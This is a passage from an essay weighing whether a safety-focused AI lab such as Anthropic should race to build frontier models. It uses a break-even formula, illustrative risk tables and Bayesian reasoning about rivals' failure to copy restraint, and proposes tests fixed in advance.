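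Mowshowitz accepts that the race to the top exists, but he objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this could be a worthwhile tradeoff only if careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptably small. Amodei believes they can. To anyone who doesn't, rivals that match both Anthropic's practices and its speed have made the world more dangerous.

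Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could race to the top from second place, or from joint first. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that being ahead pulls others upward more strongly but also speeds up the field, and he says in a footnote that the method still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. So even someone who accepts the case for being a frontier lab needs a separate argument that the extra influence of being first is worth the extra speed.

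Mowshowitz also has a small worry that other companies may get an exaggerated idea of how much researchers care about Anthropic's practices, because candidates who want to fit in there have a reason to praise them. He thinks the effect is usually good, but it could weaken if rivals later find out that salary mattered more.

### A break-even condition

Most of this disagreement comes down to a comparison. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe if the firm stays out of the race, *f* the chance that by joining it improves its rivals' practice, and *s* the share of the risk that the improvement would remove. Let *a* be the risk that the firm adds by making the race faster. Joining lowers the total risk if

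*f* × *s* × *R* > *a*

Suppose that *f* is 0.5, *s* is 0.2 and *R* is 10 per cent. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 per cent, or one percentage point. The world is safer with the firm in the race only if the firm adds less than one point of risk by speeding the race up.

These values are only illustrations, but the formula helps show which disagreements matter. If extra speed raises the risk in proportion, *R* cancels out. With the same *f* and *s*, joining helps as long as the firm's extra speed raises the risk by less than a tenth of its original level, whether that was 2 per cent or 50. People with very different estimates of how dangerous AI is can therefore agree about whether a careful lab should join.

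The values of *f* and *s* have to belong to the same practice. An easy mistake is to take *f* from a practice that spread and *s* from a different one that would really help. The figures below are also invented, but they follow the pattern in the history of Anthropic's safety policy.

| What the firm hopes rivals will copy | Chance that they do | Share of risk removed | Break-even, if the baseline is 10% |
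|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | 90% | 2% | 0.18 points |
| A costly but bearable safeguard | 50% | 20% | 1 point |
| A binding promise to pause | 2% | 50% | 0.1 points |

On these numbers, a practice of moderate cost could justify much more acceleration than either of the other two. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a framework, but that adds little to the case for joining the race if the frameworks rarely change what a company builds.

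The added risk is the hardest part to estimate. One way is to ask how much an extra year of preparation would reduce the risk. If it would cut the risk from 10 to 8 per cent, and shorter periods help in proportion, then a firm that brings dangerous AI forward by six months adds about one percentage point of risk and only breaks even. If an extra year would halve the risk, the firm breaks even when it brings dangerous AI forward by about ten weeks.

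This makes the timing of Amodei's views important. If studying the models of 2023 was, as he puts it, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, then speeding up the race in those years wasted little useful research time. But he now puts a high value on extra time, so by his own reasoning it costs much more to accelerate now than it did when Anthropic was founded, and a calculation that favoured joining then may not favour staying in the lead. (Laboratory research is also not the only use of time. Legislatures and the public could have used the early years too.)

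Mowshowitz's point about second place fits the same formula. Suppose that a leading lab has a 50 per cent chance of improving its rivals' practice and adds 0.8 points of risk, while a lab in second place has a 40 per cent chance and adds 0.3 points. With the other values unchanged, the leader reduces total risk by 0.2 points and the second-placed lab by 0.5, so both pass the test but the second-placed lab does more good.

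The formula leaves out what the firm achieves without changing its rivals' practice, for example by winning customers from a less careful company. A firm that passes the test may still have better options. Suppose joining removes 1 point of risk and adds 0.9, for a net reduction of 0.1. If the same people left the industry and campaigned for a law, with a 5 per cent chance of removing 30 per cent of the risk, they would remove 0.15 points on average without speeding anything up.

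### What a failed attempt proves

Suppose a firm has restrained itself for nine months and no rival has followed. At the start, its managers thought there was a 50 per cent chance that its rivals were willing to follow, and a 50 per cent chance that they never would. They expected willing rivals to have a 40 per cent chance of following in any given quarter.

A following rival stays silent for three quarters with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. A rival that never follows is certain to. So the chance that the rivals are of the following kind is now

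(0.5 × 0.216) / (0.5 × 0.216 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 18 per cent

| Quarters without a follower | Chance that rivals are of the following kind | Chance that they follow in the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 38% | 15% |
| 2 | 26% | 11% |
| 3 | 18% | 7% |
| 4 | 11% | 5% |

This weakens the case for waiting. In the earlier stag hunt, a firm loses as much in each period of lone restraint as it gains in each period of joint restraint. At the outset, waiting one quarter is worth the loss if joint restraint would then last more than five quarters. After three quarters without a response, joint restraint would have to last about 14 quarters, or three and a half years.

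The result depends on the 40 per cent figure, however. Harvard's dean of admissions expected other universities to take three to five years to respond to a large change. If a following rival takes five years on average, its chance of moving in any quarter is about 5 per cent. Three quarters without a response then lower the 50 per cent to 46, so a firm that gives up after nine months in such an industry has learned almost nothing about its rivals. Lowering it to 18 would take more than seven years without a response.

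The first mover learns even less from its rivals' failure to respond if they couldn't see what it was doing, as with Anthropic's unreleased chatbot. If they expected it to give up soon, their failure to respond is mainly evidence about its reputation for following through.

Suppose the silence does indicate that the rivals probably won't follow. The managers may feel that they have tried the decent option and are now free to race. They have evidence on one of Green's conditions, because refusing has not discouraged the others. But they have learned nothing about how much harm they would do by joining in, or whether joining would encourage more harm.

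The failure may even weaken the argument for joining. The race to the top works only if rivals copy good practices, and they have just failed to copy one. If the chance of improving their practice falls in the same way, from 50 to 18 per cent, the break-even, which is the most risk the firm can add and still justify joining, drops from 1 percentage point to about 0.36. The firm can fairly answer that a pause is a far bigger sacrifice than, say, a filter against biological weapons, and that rivals who refused the pause may still accept the filter. But the calculation then has to use the smaller benefit of the less demanding practice.

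A firm that has given up on persuading its rivals by example could also leave the industry, campaign for a law, or do safety work without building frontier models. If rivals won't follow voluntarily, a law becomes more valuable, and a firm that has measured its losses can help make the case for one, as StubHub did. METR's escape clause likewise put intensive lobbying ahead of further scaling.

Safety work away from the frontier has become more practical than it looked in 2023. Anthropic argued then that researchers needed access to large models, which is not quite the same as needing to build them. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic have that access, so someone who wants to study dangerous systems no longer has to found a company that makes them. The evaluators still depend on the lab's permission, though, and can't decide how it trains its models.

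None of these options is always better than racing. A small firm that leaves may have no influence on legislators, and its researchers may go to work for a less careful rival. But even after an attempt at restraint fails, the managers have to compare the options before deciding to race.

### Tests fixed in advance

The people who estimate the benefits of joining are usually the ones who would profit from it, and small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If a firm overestimates its influence, the value of its safety practices and the danger from its rivals by 50% each, its estimate of the benefit will be more than three times too large. With the values used above, it would think it could add 3.4 points of risk and break even, when the true limit was 1 point.

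This need not involve any dishonesty. Rendall writes that George should be suspicious of his own motives even if taking the job would be for the best, because people are easily tempted to see a self-serving choice as the right one. He thinks people often do better by following a good general rule than by calculating each case afresh. Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. The same problem leads him to question whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

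A firm can guard against this by deciding how it will judge an attempt before it knows the result. It would write down which rivals matter, what they would have to do to count as followers, and by when. It would also record who will judge the attempt and what the firm will do if it fails, with options including leaving and lobbying. The deadline should reflect how long rivals need to respond, which is months for a change to website prices and years for a change in admissions.

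If a firm publishes such a test, rivals can wait for the deadline to pass, as other universities could when Harvard set one in 2006. The firm could instead give the deadline to an outside body and announce only that one exists. Rivals would then not know how long they had to hold out, and the outside body would notice if the firm moved the date. If an outside evaluator held a copy of Karnofsky's private list of circumstances that could justify a unilateral pause, outsiders could at least learn later whether Anthropic had acted on it.

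Karnofsky felt pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models had not reached a threshold, which is also a reason not to make such a test too mechanical. A test of rivals' behaviour is easier to apply honestly than a test of a model's dangerous abilities, because outsiders can see whether a competitor has stopped selling a product or published a report. But people can still dispute whether the competitor was following another company's example.

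The same discipline should apply to a firm that is already racing. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him. A test of the race to the top would be easier to write. Anthropic could list the practices it hopes its rivals will adopt, ask an outsider to record what each company does now, and check again after two years. Including some practices that no recruit has ever mentioned to a rival would help, because if those spread just as fast, recruitment probably isn't why the others spread.

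Such a test is worth setting early because leaving gets harder with time. A company that joins the race to improve its rivals' behavior takes on investors, customers and employees with shares, and most of them will have their own reasons to conclude that the strategy is working.
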